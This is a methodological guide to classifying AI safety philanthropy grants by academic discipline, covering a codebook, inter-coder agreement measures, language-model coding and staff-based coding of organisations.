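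Philosophy needs the most care. An analyst who counted only FoR group 5003 would miss applied ethics (5001), including "ethical use of new technology" (500103). A similar field on the fairness and ethics of computer systems (460805) is classified under computing. Political philosophy has one code under philosophy and another under political science. The analyst should settle these cases before coding starts. Otherwise, someone who wants to show that philosophy is neglected could redraw the boundary until the figure looks low enough.

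### From safety labels to disciplines

Coders will meet the same safety labels hundreds of times, so a crosswalk from labels to disciplines saves work and keeps the coding consistent. The assignments below are judgement calls, and another analyst might reasonably change some.

| Safety label | Discipline by method | FoR | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Computer science | 4611 | 1.2 |
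| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | Computer science | 4611 | 1.2 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | Computer science | 4611 | 1.2 |
| Information security | Computer science | 4604 | 1.2 |
| AI liability | Law | 48 | 5.5 |
| Moral status of AI systems | Philosophy | 5001 or 5003 | 6.3, or possibly 1.2 |
| AI governance | **No single answer:** law, political science, economics or computer science | 48, 44, 38 or 46 | 5.5, 5.6, 5.2 or 1.2 |
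| Evaluations | **No single answer:** computer science, psychology or biology | 46, 52 or 31 | 1.2, 5.1 or 1.6 |
| Forecasting | **No single answer:** statistics, economics or psychology | 4905, 38 or 52 | 1.1, 5.2 or 5.1 |
| Agent foundations | **No single answer:** mathematics, philosophy or computer science | 49, 5003 or 4613 | 1.1, 6.3 or 1.2 |
| Cooperative AI | **No single answer:** economics, computer science, philosophy or political science | 38, 46, 5003 or 4408 | 5.2, 1.2, 6.3 or 5.6 |

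Coders can usually assign an AI governance grant to a discipline by its expected output. A proposed liability rule counts as law, a study of how states negotiate counts as political science, and a method for checking what a chip has been used for counts as computer science or engineering.

Evaluations are tests of what AI systems can do or tend to do. Most count as computer science, because the researchers write software to run them. But a trial of whether people change their minds after talking to a chatbot uses psychologists' methods, and the OECD includes human–machine relations in psychology. Tests of whether a model can help someone handle a virus may need biologists to design the tasks.

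Forecasting projects belong in different disciplines, even though FoR has a field called "economic models and forecasting" (380203). That field fits a model of how AI affects growth, but a project that asks experts for probabilities and scores their accuracy is closer to psychology, and one that extrapolates trends in computing power is mostly statistics.

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents, such as how a perfectly rational agent should reason about copies of itself. The schemes classify this kind of work differently. FoR lists decision theory as a field of philosophy (500303), whereas the older ERC keywords list it under economics, with game theory. The ERC's *Panel structure 2024 calls* lists logic and the mathematical foundations of computer science under mathematics. Judged by method, a project that proves theorems should count as mathematics, and one that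 mostly argues about what rationality requires should count as philosophy.

Cooperative AI poses the same difficulty, since game theory fits within economics while FoR lists multi-agent systems under AI (460202). The Carnegie Mellon lab that the Cooperative AI Foundation funded is a good candidate for more than one label.

If the description doesn't settle one of these cases, the coder shouldn't divide the grant equally among the disciplines in the table, because that would assign philosophy a third of every vaguely described agent foundations grant, even those that funded no philosophy.

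### A short codebook

The following rules are enough for a first tally by method:

1. Code each award to one recipient as one grant. If the funder gives separate amounts for separate projects, code each project.
2. Decide first whether the money pays for research. If it doesn't, or if the grant is general support, use one of the codes in the table below.
3. Code what the researchers will do. Ignore the topic they study and the people they hope to influence.
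4. Give each research grant one main discipline, the one that accounts for the largest part of the work.
5. If a second or third discipline accounts for at least a quarter of the work, also record weights in quarters that add up to one.
6. If a grant mixes research with other activities, divide it according to the published budget. If there is no budget, use the activity that probably costs most, and if that isn't clear, use "cannot tell".
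7. Record the research agenda separately. Use it to choose a discipline only where the crosswalk has a single answer.
8. If the discipline is clear but isn't on the list, use "other discipline" and write down its name.
9. Copy the words that decided the label into a notes column.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building | Training, fellowships without a research project, events and infrastructure other than computing | Open Philanthropy's grant to ARENA, which trains engineers |
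| General support | Money the grantee may spend on any of its work | The $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Computing hardware | Chips, servers or cloud credits that several projects share | A cluster for a group of university labs (hypothetical) |
| Advocacy | Campaigns, lobbying and media work | The $2,320,000 for Global Shield |
| Cannot tell | The description doesn't show what work the money funds, or in which discipline | The $39,000 for forecasting and governance at San José State University |

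Rules 4 and 5 ask for a main discipline and, for some grants, weights as well. Using one label is simpler, but it can leave out a discipline that usually has a secondary role. Suppose philosophers do a quarter of the work on each of twelve equal grants, and computer scientists do the rest. Philosophy gets no credit if each grant has one label, but it gets the equivalent of three grants under fractional coding, which splits each grant by its weights. For large or complex projects, the Australian Bureau of Statistics recommends listing several fields, each with its proportion of the spending, or choosing a single primary field where the split is too difficult.

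Fractional coding is weak because grant descriptions rarely specify how much of the work each person does. A coder who writes "0.35 philosophy" after reading two sentences is guessing. Using quarters makes it clear that the fractions are rough estimates, and because coders also record the main label, the analyst can compute the shares with either the fractions or the main labels.

Mixed grants are common. UCLA's grant, for example, covers a fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance, and its description gives no budget. If the fellows do research, most of the money probably pays for legal scholarship, so the whole grant counts as law. If the fellowship is mainly training, field-building is the better code. A coder who can't find out which applies should choose "cannot tell".

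The computing hardware code excludes a research team's own computing costs, which belong to its project, and research on chip design, which is engineering. The advocacy code covers a policy institute's campaign for export controls but not its study of them, which is research. For field-building grants, the analyst can add a column for the trainees' discipline, such as "computer science" for ARENA, and use it to make a second tally that includes training.

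The general support code applies even when the grantee's main activity seems obvious. Under this rule, coding from descriptions would leave almost all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money without a discipline. Coders may be able to assign one later from the staff's training or the organisation's papers. Until then, showing the money as general support is more accurate than guessing.

### Reporting money without a discipline

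The results need to list the money under these five codes separately. In an invented portfolio of $100 million, $40 million goes to computer science, $10 million to law and political science, and $5 million to philosophy. Another $30 million goes to field-building, general support, computing hardware and advocacy, and coders can't classify the last $15 million. Computer science receives 40 percent of all the money but 73 percent of the money assigned to a discipline. If an analyst published only the 73 percent figure, readers wouldn't know that it is based on just 55 percent of the portfolio.

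Dividing the unclassified money among the disciplines in proportion to their known shares could overstate computer science, because vague grants probably differ from clear ones. "Governance" identifies a discipline less often than "interpretability" does, so the "cannot tell" group may contain more law and political science than the rest of the portfolio.

Reporting a range is more honest. If the analyst treats the "cannot tell" money like the hidden grants, philosophy receives between 5 and 20 percent of all the money. Most of the other $30 million shouldn't widen that range, because a campaign or a training camp has no research discipline. General support is the exception because part of it pays for research, so the analyst should report its total separately from the other codes.

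## Coding grants from their descriptions

A codebook works only if the grant descriptions contain the facts its rules depend on. Many funders publish only a sentence or two about each grant, which often doesn't show what the researchers will do.

### What a one-sentence description shows

Open Philanthropy lists a $100,000 grant for Professor Samet Oymak's "empirical and theoretical research on AI control and scalable oversight". (AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to work against their users.) This description is very useful to a coder because the crosswalk assigns scalable oversight to computer science. The main doubt is how much of the work is theory, since a project that consists mostly of proving theorems would count as mathematics.

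The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $828,049 for "staff salaries and other operational costs, including researcher development". A coder can see from this what the money buys but not what the staff study, so the grant counts as general support. The Safe AI Forum received two grants totaling $1,167,513 "to support its work on AI policy". That work could be political science research, meetings between scientists or advocacy, so the only safe code is "cannot tell".

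Less than 5 percent of the $2.1 million in these entries is assigned to a discipline. The entries are illustrations and can't show how common the problem is.

Candid deals with vague descriptions on a much larger scale, since it processes about three million grants a year. According to its *Grants data fact sheet*, staff need evidence in the text for every code they apply. If the text is too vague, the grant gets the codes of the organisation that received it. This makes sense for a database that people search by subject. In a tally by method, though, it would mix evidence about the grantee with evidence about the work, so codes taken from the recipient belong in a separate column.

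### The pilot sample

Before anyone codes the whole list, two people should try the codebook on a sample of perhaps 100 grants. If the claim concerns a small discipline, it's better to draw extra grants from groups that probably contain it, such as those with "governance", "ethics" or "law" in the title. If philosophy accounts for 5 percent of the grants, a simple random sample of 100 will contain only about five philosophy grants, too few to show whether the coders can recognise them. The analyst should record what fraction of each group was sampled, so that the results can be weighted back to the full portfolio.

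Both coders get the same titles, descriptions and codebook. They don't see each other's labels, because a person who sees a proposed label may accept it without much thought. Hiding the grantee's name also helps when the tally is by method. The analyst calculates the coders' agreement before they discuss any grant, since agreement after a discussion mostly shows that they can reach a compromise.

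### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of grants that both coders labeled the same way. It can be high even if the codebook is bad. When nearly every grant is for machine learning, two coders who assign labels at random in the right proportions will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

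κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. To find *p*ₑ, the rate of agreement expected by chance, the analyst takes the share of grants each coder gave a label, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the products for all the labels.

Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 grants "machine learning" and agree on 88 grants. Their labels must then look like this:

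| | Coder B: machine learning | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: machine learning | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Coder A: other | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both coders would choose "machine learning" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of grants and "other" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so the chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each coder had instead put half the grants in each category, the same 88 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

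The low score reflects a real problem. The coders agreed on only four of the 16 grants that at least one of them put outside machine learning. For anyone studying the other disciplines, that disagreement matters more than the 88 percent.

Analysts often judge kappa on Landis and Koch's scale, whose labels are conventions. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scale as 0.21 to 0.40 for "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 for "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 for "substantial" and anything higher for "almost perfect". The paper warns that Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more coders, tends to be low when some categories are much more common than others, and it also reports the raw percentage of agreement.

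Another way to handle lopsided categories is to use PABAK, a variant of kappa. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses it to confirm that its human annotators rarely disagreed. With two categories, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so the coders in the example would score 0.76. That score fairly reflects how rarely they disagreed, but it hides that nearly all of the unreliability is in the small category. For a tally, it is more useful to calculate ordinary kappa for one discipline at a time, such as philosophy against everything else.

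Two coders can have a good kappa and still report different shares. For *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people marked which of 199 abstracts mentioned a relevant cohort, meaning a group of people whom researchers study together. They agreed on 176, or 88 percent, the same rate as in the invented example. The published scores imply that one person marked 30 abstracts and the other marked 45, with 26 in common. That gives a kappa of about 0.63, nearly twice the invented coders' score, but the two people would have reported shares of 15 and 23 percent. The invented coders both report 10 percent for "other", even though they mostly put different grants in that category. An analyst should therefore publish each coder's shares, in grants and in dollars, next to the kappa.

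### Revising the codebook and coding the rest

After calculating kappa, the coders record the cause of each disagreement. If they read the same words and applied different rules, the codebook needs a clearer rule. If one of them relied on something they already knew about the grantee, the rule may be fine and the coder needs a reminder to use only the description. If the description is vague, no new rule will help, and the grant belongs under "cannot tell".

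The coders then try the revised codebook on grants they haven't seen, because they will remember the ones they have already coded. If they still can't separate two disciplines, such as law and political science, the analyst can merge them and report one combined share. A kappa above 0.6 for each discipline is a reasonable target.

The rest of the list may not need automated coding. In a trial described in the next part, undergraduates could comfortably classify two to three hundred research abstracts in half a day. Even if looking up the rules and copying out the deciding words made the work several times slower, two people could code Coefficient Giving's 232 grants from 2025 within a week. Trace's list of more than 4,500 grants would take one person about nine days at the students' speed and much longer with proper notes, so automated coding starts to make sense there. A model also makes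 it easy to recode everything when the rules change.

Combining software with human review is often best. Candid runs all the grants in its data through software, and its staff also review about 25,000 a year, mainly those of $250,000 or more from the largest American funders. The reviewed grants are less than 1 percent of the total but about 15 percent of the money. A single AI safety grant can exceed $100 million, so coding a few dozen of the largest by hand could cover most of the dollars.

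### Students against older software

Goh, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts*, compared people with software on a task very similar to coding grants. They used 2,523 abstracts of projects funded by ERC Starting Grants between 2009 and 2016. The task was to assign each abstract to one of 19 review panels in the physical and life sciences, and the correct answer was the panel that had handled the application.

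The human classifiers were 63 undergraduates and, in a separate stage, 26 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, all at a university in Singapore. Each undergraduate studied 190 or 380 labelled abstracts in the morning, classified 247 new ones in the afternoon, and earned more for correct answers. The best of them classified a second set, received the right answers, and classified a third. The doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had no training session. The software was a support vector machine, a standard method that learns which words separate one category from another.

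In the undergraduate stages, the models learned from the same training sets as the students. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was as follows:

| Stage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All undergraduates | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Best undergraduates | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Best undergraduates after feedback | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Postgraduates | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The models were also more accurate than the students. Only four of the 30 results from the best undergraduates after feedback beat the matching model, and no postgraduate's result did.

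The 0.91 in the last row is inflated by overlap in the models' training data. To stand in for the postgraduates' years of education, Goh and colleagues trained each model on all 2,276 abstracts outside its own test set. The test sets shared 95 abstracts and differed in at most 152, so any two models had at least 93 percent of their training data in common. Models trained on nearly the same data are likely to give the same answers, whether right or wrong. The figures between 0.51 and 0.54 are a fairer comparison because those models had four different training sets.

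People may still be able to code grants well, despite the students' low scores. The students had to choose among nineteen panels, several of which cover similar fields, such as molecular biology and cell biology. They learned from examples and had no codebook. The right answers were also open to dispute, because applicants initially choose their own panel, although a panel chair may move the application to another. A student could have identified a project's methods correctly and still been marked wrong.

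The most practical finding for a tally may be that feedback didn't improve agreement, so showing coders the right answers seems to be no substitute for writing better rules. The study also suggests that it is worth choosing coders by their trial scores, because the best undergraduates scored at least as well as the postgraduates, though the difference wasn't significant.

Freyman and colleagues classified about 278,000 NSF awards without the labelled examples that the support vector machine needed. They built a profile of associated words for each discipline from outside reference sources. Their software then grouped the abstracts into 200 clusters by vocabulary and measured how close each cluster was to each profile. They checked the result against each award's NSF directorate, division and programme, which they had not given the software.

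The method worked reasonably well for disciplines but poorly for socio-economic objectives, because the profiles for the objectives were sparse and badly formed. It would probably also do poorly with a label like "AI governance", whose vocabulary comes from several disciplines. The method also needs a very large collection. Freyman and colleagues' 200 clusters averaged nearly 1,400 abstracts each, whereas Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 would average about one per cluster.

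UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, increasingly has to classify its awards by their research content, so it built a sentence transformer, a model that represents similar texts with similar sets of numbers.

### Language models as coders

A large language model can apply a codebook without training examples. The analyst puts the rules and a grant description into the prompt and asks for a label. This suits portfolios too small to supply thousands of labelled grants.

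The closest tests so far use research papers. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization* (Shahi and Hummel, 2025) tested four freely available models on the titles and abstracts of 59,344 papers that people had already classified. The best, Llama 3.1, chose the right broad domain up to 82 percent of the time. That was up to eight points better than BERT, an older type of language model that needs labelled examples for the task.

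A later test, which Shahi and Hummel (2026), in *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, ran on 24,911 papers, used three levels of detail. It compared several ways of asking. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only the instructions and the categories, while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. In prompt chaining, the model first picks a domain, then picks from the subjects within that domain, and finally picks a topic within that subject. For Llama 3.1, the percentages of exact matches were:

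| Prompt | Domain (4 options) | Subject (14 options) | Topic (40 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Few-shot | 87.2 | 71.2 | 32.8 |
| Prompt chaining | 90.1 | 78.5 | 46.8 |

The subject column is the most relevant to a tally with about ten disciplines. Accuracy there was 24 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst, so an analyst should try several prompts on the pilot sample before choosing one. The models date from mid-2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test included no arts or humanities papers, so it doesn't measure how well a model recognises philosophy.

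Coding methods have been tested less on grant proposals. In *Research Entity Extraction and Topic Detection from UKRI Grant Proposals*, Ruan, Salatino and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Mistral, to pick out important terms, such as research topics, methods and tools, from the abstracts of 42 funded British projects. They then passed those terms to a separate classifier. Two of the researchers judged 38 of the 42 resulting topics correct, compared with 30 when the classifier used terms from older software. With the older software's terms, the classifier put a study of how plant roots branch under mechanical engineering.

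This is encouraging, but 38 out of 42 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 78 to 96 percent. The two reviewers also saw the proposed topics before judging them, which probably made them more lenient than blind coders. In this comparison, Mistral supplied the terms but did not choose the topics.

Coding by method may be harder than coding by topic. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people coded 911 abstracts to check a language model's work. Kappa was only 0.58 for identifying the research methods in an abstract, but 0.81 between the coders and the model for sorting methods into AI and non-AI. The coders found both tasks difficult and agreed with one another about 79 percent of the time on the first and 75 percent on the second. Tallying grants by method requires something like the first task, although it only has to identify the discipline the methods come from.

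Agreement between human coders is a sensible benchmark for a model. In the study of cohorts, the model matched one of the two coders better than the coders matched each other, with an F1 score of 0.82 against 0.69, but it matched the other coder less well, at 0.65. (F1 combines precision, the share of marked items that belong in the category, with recall, the share of items in the category that get marked.) The study attributes this to the model applying the instructions more narrowly and giving more weight to each abstract's topic. An analyst who saw only the 0.82 would think the model was excellent, but the score mostly reflects that the model's interpretation of the instructions was closer to one coder's than to the other's.

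Running several models and accepting a label when they agree doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) had seven models classify 1,097 records of laboratory tests, and every pair agreed with a kappa above 0.9. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can share mistakes, just as the near-identical support vector machines could. But when models disagree, the grant is probably hard to classify, so it's a good idea to send it to a person.

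### What the prompt should ask

The wording of the question can change the measured share of grants in a field as much as the choice of model can. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to screen 58,746 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They told it to count a project as AI only if developing or applying AI had a substantive role, and not if the project just used ordinary statistics or computing. The model labelled 15.9 percent as AI, and a looser question would have produced a higher figure from the same abstracts.

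In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a much worse prompt when they had ChatGPT help decide which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies, a plaintiff in the resulting lawsuit, lists among its evidence a spreadsheet of 1,162 grant descriptions that a DOGE official submitted to ChatGPT. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and, as Fortune (2026) reported, asked for "Yes" or "No" and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. According to the SDNY Blog, which covers New York's federal courts, the judge found that the officials had relied heavily on ChatGPT and had given it only cursory descriptions. She ruled the mass termination unconstitutional because it discriminated by viewpoint.

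The case was about cancelling grants, which has higher stakes than tallying them, but its prompt broke several rules of good coding that apply to both. It didn't define the category, the phrase "at all" allowed the model to include remote connections, and "cannot tell" wasn't an available answer.

When a language model codes grants for a tally, its prompt should contain a closed list of labels and the full codebook, including "cannot tell" and the other codes for money without a discipline. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) instead had GPT-4.1 describe 4,414 NSF award titles in its own words, with one to three subfields each. This produced 4,300 different terms, which further rounds of automated grouping reduced to 46 domains. AI and machine learning made up 23.1 percent of the labels, but because an award could have up to three labels, the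 share of awards with at least one in AI and machine learning could be anywhere from about 19 to 58 percent. Giving each grant one main discipline avoids this ambiguity.

Finally, the prompt should ask the model to quote the words that support the label. Models sometimes produce terms that aren't in the text. In the test on British grants, Mistral produced an average of 1.56 such terms per abstract, and GPT-4o produced 2.84. A text search can find these errors, and a person should review any grant whose quotation isn't in the description.

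### Short entries and famous grantees

Accuracy on full abstracts may not carry over to philanthropic grants, whose descriptions can be much shorter. The British abstracts averaged about 2,700 characters, including their titles, and the shortest had 404. Open Philanthropy's sentence about Oymak's research has fewer than 160. When Shahi and Hummel looked through 100 of Llama's errors in their second test, they found that very short abstracts, some with only four or five words, were a likely cause. They had tried to exclude papers without abstracts because the field can be hard to predict from a title alone. At least one published tally of AI safety grants relied mostly on the grants' names, which contain about as much information as a paper's title.

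A short description is sometimes enough to code a grant. *Resource allocation for biomedical research* tested a method for assigning diseases to health grants and found that 42 of 43 assignments from titles were right, but only 37 of 44 from abstracts. The grants assigned from titles may have been the easy cases, in which the title named the disease. Among the 28 grants that the method got wrong or left unclassified, 11 had unspecific or highly technical wording and seven were about general topics. Successful coding seems to depend on whether the text names what the coder is looking for. A coder can assign a grant to computer science if its title includes "interpretability", but might not be able to identify a discipline from a whole page about "AI policy".

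A person will usually notice when a description is too short to settle the discipline, but a language model may choose one based on information about the grantee in its training data. Given the "General support" entry for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a model trained on a lot of text about the institute could easily answer "mathematics" or "computer science", with a plausible explanation, even though the entry contains no evidence for either.

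*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tested how language models labelled political statements with and without an Austrian party's name attached. An earlier study had found that party names changed human coders' decisions only for parties at the ideological extremes, but the models' labels also changed for the main centre-left and centre-right parties. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with grants, but a famous grantee's name could plausibly affect how a grant is labelled.

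The grantee's name is the wrong kind of evidence for a tally by method, even though it may well lead to the right answer, because it shows what the grantee usually does and not what this grant pays for. Using it also treats grantees unequally, since a model can guess a well-known laboratory's discipline from its name but will have to code an unknown researcher with an equally vague description as "cannot tell". If philosophers and lawyers receive more of their money as small grants to individuals, their share would look too low.

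An analyst can test whether names influence the labels by running the model twice, once on the full entry and once with the names of all people and organisations replaced by a neutral word such as "grantee". If a label changes, the name was probably influencing it. A stricter test swaps the names, for instance by attaching a law school to an interpretability project. The labels from the version without names are the ones to keep for a tally by method, even though more of them will be "cannot tell".

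Published tests can overstate accuracy when the answers are available online. Goh and colleagues dropped one student's later results because accuracy of 89 and 97 percent suggested that the student had looked up the panels online. A language model may have seen the same pages during training, and the categories of many research papers are public too. Its accuracy could therefore be higher on old, public records than on a grant from last month.

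### Checking a fresh sample

When the model or the coders have finished coding the list, the analyst draws a new sample and has two people code it without seeing the existing labels. The two resolve any disagreements, and the analyst compares their labels with those in the list. Labels that came with the data, such as the AI-assigned cause tags in Trace, need the same check before anyone relies on them.

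The sample has to be new because a codebook or prompt will look more accurate on the grants used to develop it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.93 between its authors and GPT-5.4-mini, but these come from the same 150 papers that the authors used to calibrate their categories, so agreement on new papers could be lower.

Stable overall shares also don't guarantee that individual labels are reliable. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) describes training software to sort 26,510 health projects by type of research. The researchers coded more and more projects by hand until the overall shares stopped changing much, at 100 projects. A random check then found that experts agreed with the software 82 percent of the time.

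Checking 100 grants gives only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. If 90 labels are right, the true accuracy is probably between 83 and 94 percent. For a small discipline such as philosophy, the sample has to include both grants the model labeled as philosophy, to measure how many of those labels are wrong, and grants it labeled as something else, to find philosophy grants it missed. There may be only a few missed grants among hundreds of machine learning grants, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from vague entries and from agendas such as agent foundations and cooperative AI.

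## Coding grants from the grantee's department and training

A general support grant has no project to code, but a coder can usually find out where the recipient organisation's researchers work and what they studied. These labels go in their own columns.

### From a grant to a person

The coder first identifies the lead researcher, which is easy when the grant description names one. Open Philanthropy named Jakob Mökander as the leader of $636,000 of AI governance work at the Tony Blair Institute. It also named Kevin Jablonka for an approximately $829,000 project at Friedrich Schiller University Jena to test whether AI agents can solve problems in organic chemistry. Other grants take more searching. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists a 2020 grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) "for Thompson", but the title of a $3.6 million MIT grant from 2025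 gives only the topic, AI trends and impacts. Thompson may have led both projects, but a coder should confirm that before giving both grants the same label.

The coder next records the researcher's department on the date of the award. People change jobs, so for an old grant, an archived copy of the staff page is safer than the current one.

The third step is to record the field of the researcher's highest completed degree, which stays the same when the researcher changes employer. For example, in 2020 Open Philanthropy made one grant directly to the researcher Lohn and another to the think tank RAND for Lohn's work, and both grants get the same degree label. If someone has two degrees at the same level, the coder uses the later one. If nobody can find the degree, the coder enters "unknown" instead of guessing from the person's job.

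### Coding an organisation from its staff list

When a grant supports a whole organisation, the coder needs a staff list from about the award date. Each discipline's share is

*s* = *T*ₐ / *T*

where *T* is the number of full-time-equivalent research staff and *T*ₐ is the number whose highest degree is in that discipline. Two half-time researchers count as one person.

Suppose a think tank receives $2 million and employs ten full-time researchers, five trained in computer science, three in political science and two in philosophy. Philosophy's share is 20 percent, or $400,000. If the think tank also has ten people in operations and communications, four of them with philosophy degrees, counting all the staff would raise philosophy's share to 30 percent, or $600,000, even though the think tank would be doing no more philosophical research.

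The list should also exclude people the grant doesn't pay. For example, the economist Robin Hanson was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant for his work went to George Mason University.

Staff lists work less well for organisations that do more than research. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI-related issues, develops policy and runs educational programmes. Dividing the whole grant by the researchers' degrees would count some of the advocacy as political science or law. It's better to divide only the part that pays for research, if the organisation's accounts show it, and otherwise to report the whole grant separately as "research staff's training, mixed activities".

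### What the registers contain

The Research Organization Registry (ROR), a free register, gives each organisation a permanent identifier and lists its other names, which helps an analyst recognise one university under several spellings. It covers more than 125,000 organisations (ROR, 2026), but not university departments. ROR's *General questions* explains that departments open, close and merge too often to suit a permanent register, though users may add their own lists of them. Dimensions also identifies only the university, not the department.

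According to ROR's *Requesting registry updates*, research institutes and laboratories can have their own identifiers if they are largely independent or researchers often cite them without naming the parent organisation. ROR excludes single-person organisations and looks for publications in which several people name the organisation. A safety nonprofit that started last year may therefore be missing from the registry.

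ORCID serves a similar purpose for people. Researchers can list their employment and education on their profiles, and ORCID's *Download the public data file* has yearly copies from 2020 to 2025. The older copies can show what a profile contained near the award date.

SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counted 12.9 million affiliations in the 2024 ORCID file. Researchers had entered 97.5 percent of them, and institutions had supplied nearly all the rest. The self-reported entries may well be accurate, but researchers don't have to update them after changing jobs.

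Many ORCID profiles don't list a job. *Open Reproducible Publication Research* (2023) found employment information in only 23 percent of the profiles in its copy of the data. The figure was 73 percent among the 190,455 profiles in *Exploring ORCID adoption and metadata presence in Spain’s research landscape*, but a study that has to work out which country people are in may be more likely to pick up fuller profiles.

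ORCID coverage also varies by field. *Discovering Scholarly Orphans Using ORCID* (2017) compared ORCID users with people earning doctorates and found that engineering, the social sciences and the humanities were underrepresented among users, while the physical sciences were overrepresented. That comparison is old, but *ORCID identifier adoption in Spanish scholarly communication* also found limited use in journal articles, especially in the humanities. If an analyst dropped every grantee without a profile, philosophy would probably lose a larger share of its grants than physics. The Spanish study found a profile for every ERC grantee it examined, so coverage may be better for established academics. For other grantees, coders will need CVs, personal websites and university thesis records.

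### The institute in the philosophy faculty

A grantee's department can be a poor guide to its work, as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, and it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy until it closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history. A tally by department would count the full £14.9 million as philosophy funding.

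Much of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) work was outside philosophy. It hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and later set up a biosafety team. Its AI governance team started in 2017 and became its largest. Bostrom said in a statement, quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, that most of the research team were by then non-philosophers. The key papers on FHI's website include work on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, the failed 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons, and accidental exposure to pathogens.

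Checking the university's records wouldn't correct the label, because Oxford's repository lists the author under the Philosophy Faculty in its entry for the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) final report.

Grants to the same institute can pay for very different work. Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35 percent of its 2017 and 2018 grants to FHI as a whole supported AI governance, but more than 90 percent of its separate grants there for the governance researcher Allan Dafoe and his team did. These percentages sort the work by research agenda, not by discipline, so we can't tell from them how much went to philosophy.

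Dafoe's team also changed hosts, which would change its discipline in a tally by department:

| Open Philanthropy grant | Host | Discipline by department |
|---|---|---|
| For Dafoe, 2017 | Yale University | That of his Yale department |
| For Dafoe, 2018 | FHI | Philosophy |
| For the governance team, 2020 | FHI | Philosophy |
| General support, 2025 ($2,995,207) | Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent nonprofit since 2021 | None |

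Open Philanthropy kept funding work on AI governance, but an analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that it had taken an interest in philosophy in 2018 and later lost it.

### Grantees without a department

A university policy centre can lack a single discipline. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford $5,423,018 for its AI Governance Initiative, which is part of the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg describes the school as an interdisciplinary structure that cuts across Oxford's faculties. The initiative's name doesn't identify a discipline either, so the coder needs a staff list. The coder also has to look up the right organisation, since Open Philanthropy paid another $35,000 for research at the Oxford initiative through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

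Independent nonprofits have no departments, and they receive a lot of the money. Universities received $11.4 million, or 41 percent, of the $27.9 million in published amounts across 25 grants that appear together on Open Philanthropy's list. Without the Oxford initiative, the share that could be classified by department falls to 21 percent of the total. These 25 grants aren't a random sample, but they suggest that coding by department alone would leave most of a portfolio unclassified. The grants to Epoch AI ($4,132,488 for general support) and Timaeus ($1,557,000 for operating expenses), both on the list, would have to be coded from staff lists.

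The same problem can arise when a grant is listed under a person's name. The list gives "Daniel Kang" as the organisation for a $680,000 grant for research on AI benchmarks, so the coder has to find his employer elsewhere.

### When the degree is out of date

A degree records what someone studied, perhaps twenty years before the grant. If a physicist or mathematician retrains through a programme such as ARENA and then receives a grant for interpretability work, a tally by training would correctly count them under physics or mathematics, even though the grant paid for computer science.

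Physics also needs its own category here. The list of disciplines for projects puts it under "other discipline", which makes sense when few grants pay for physics experiments. Using the same grouping for grantees would hide physicists who have moved into machine learning.

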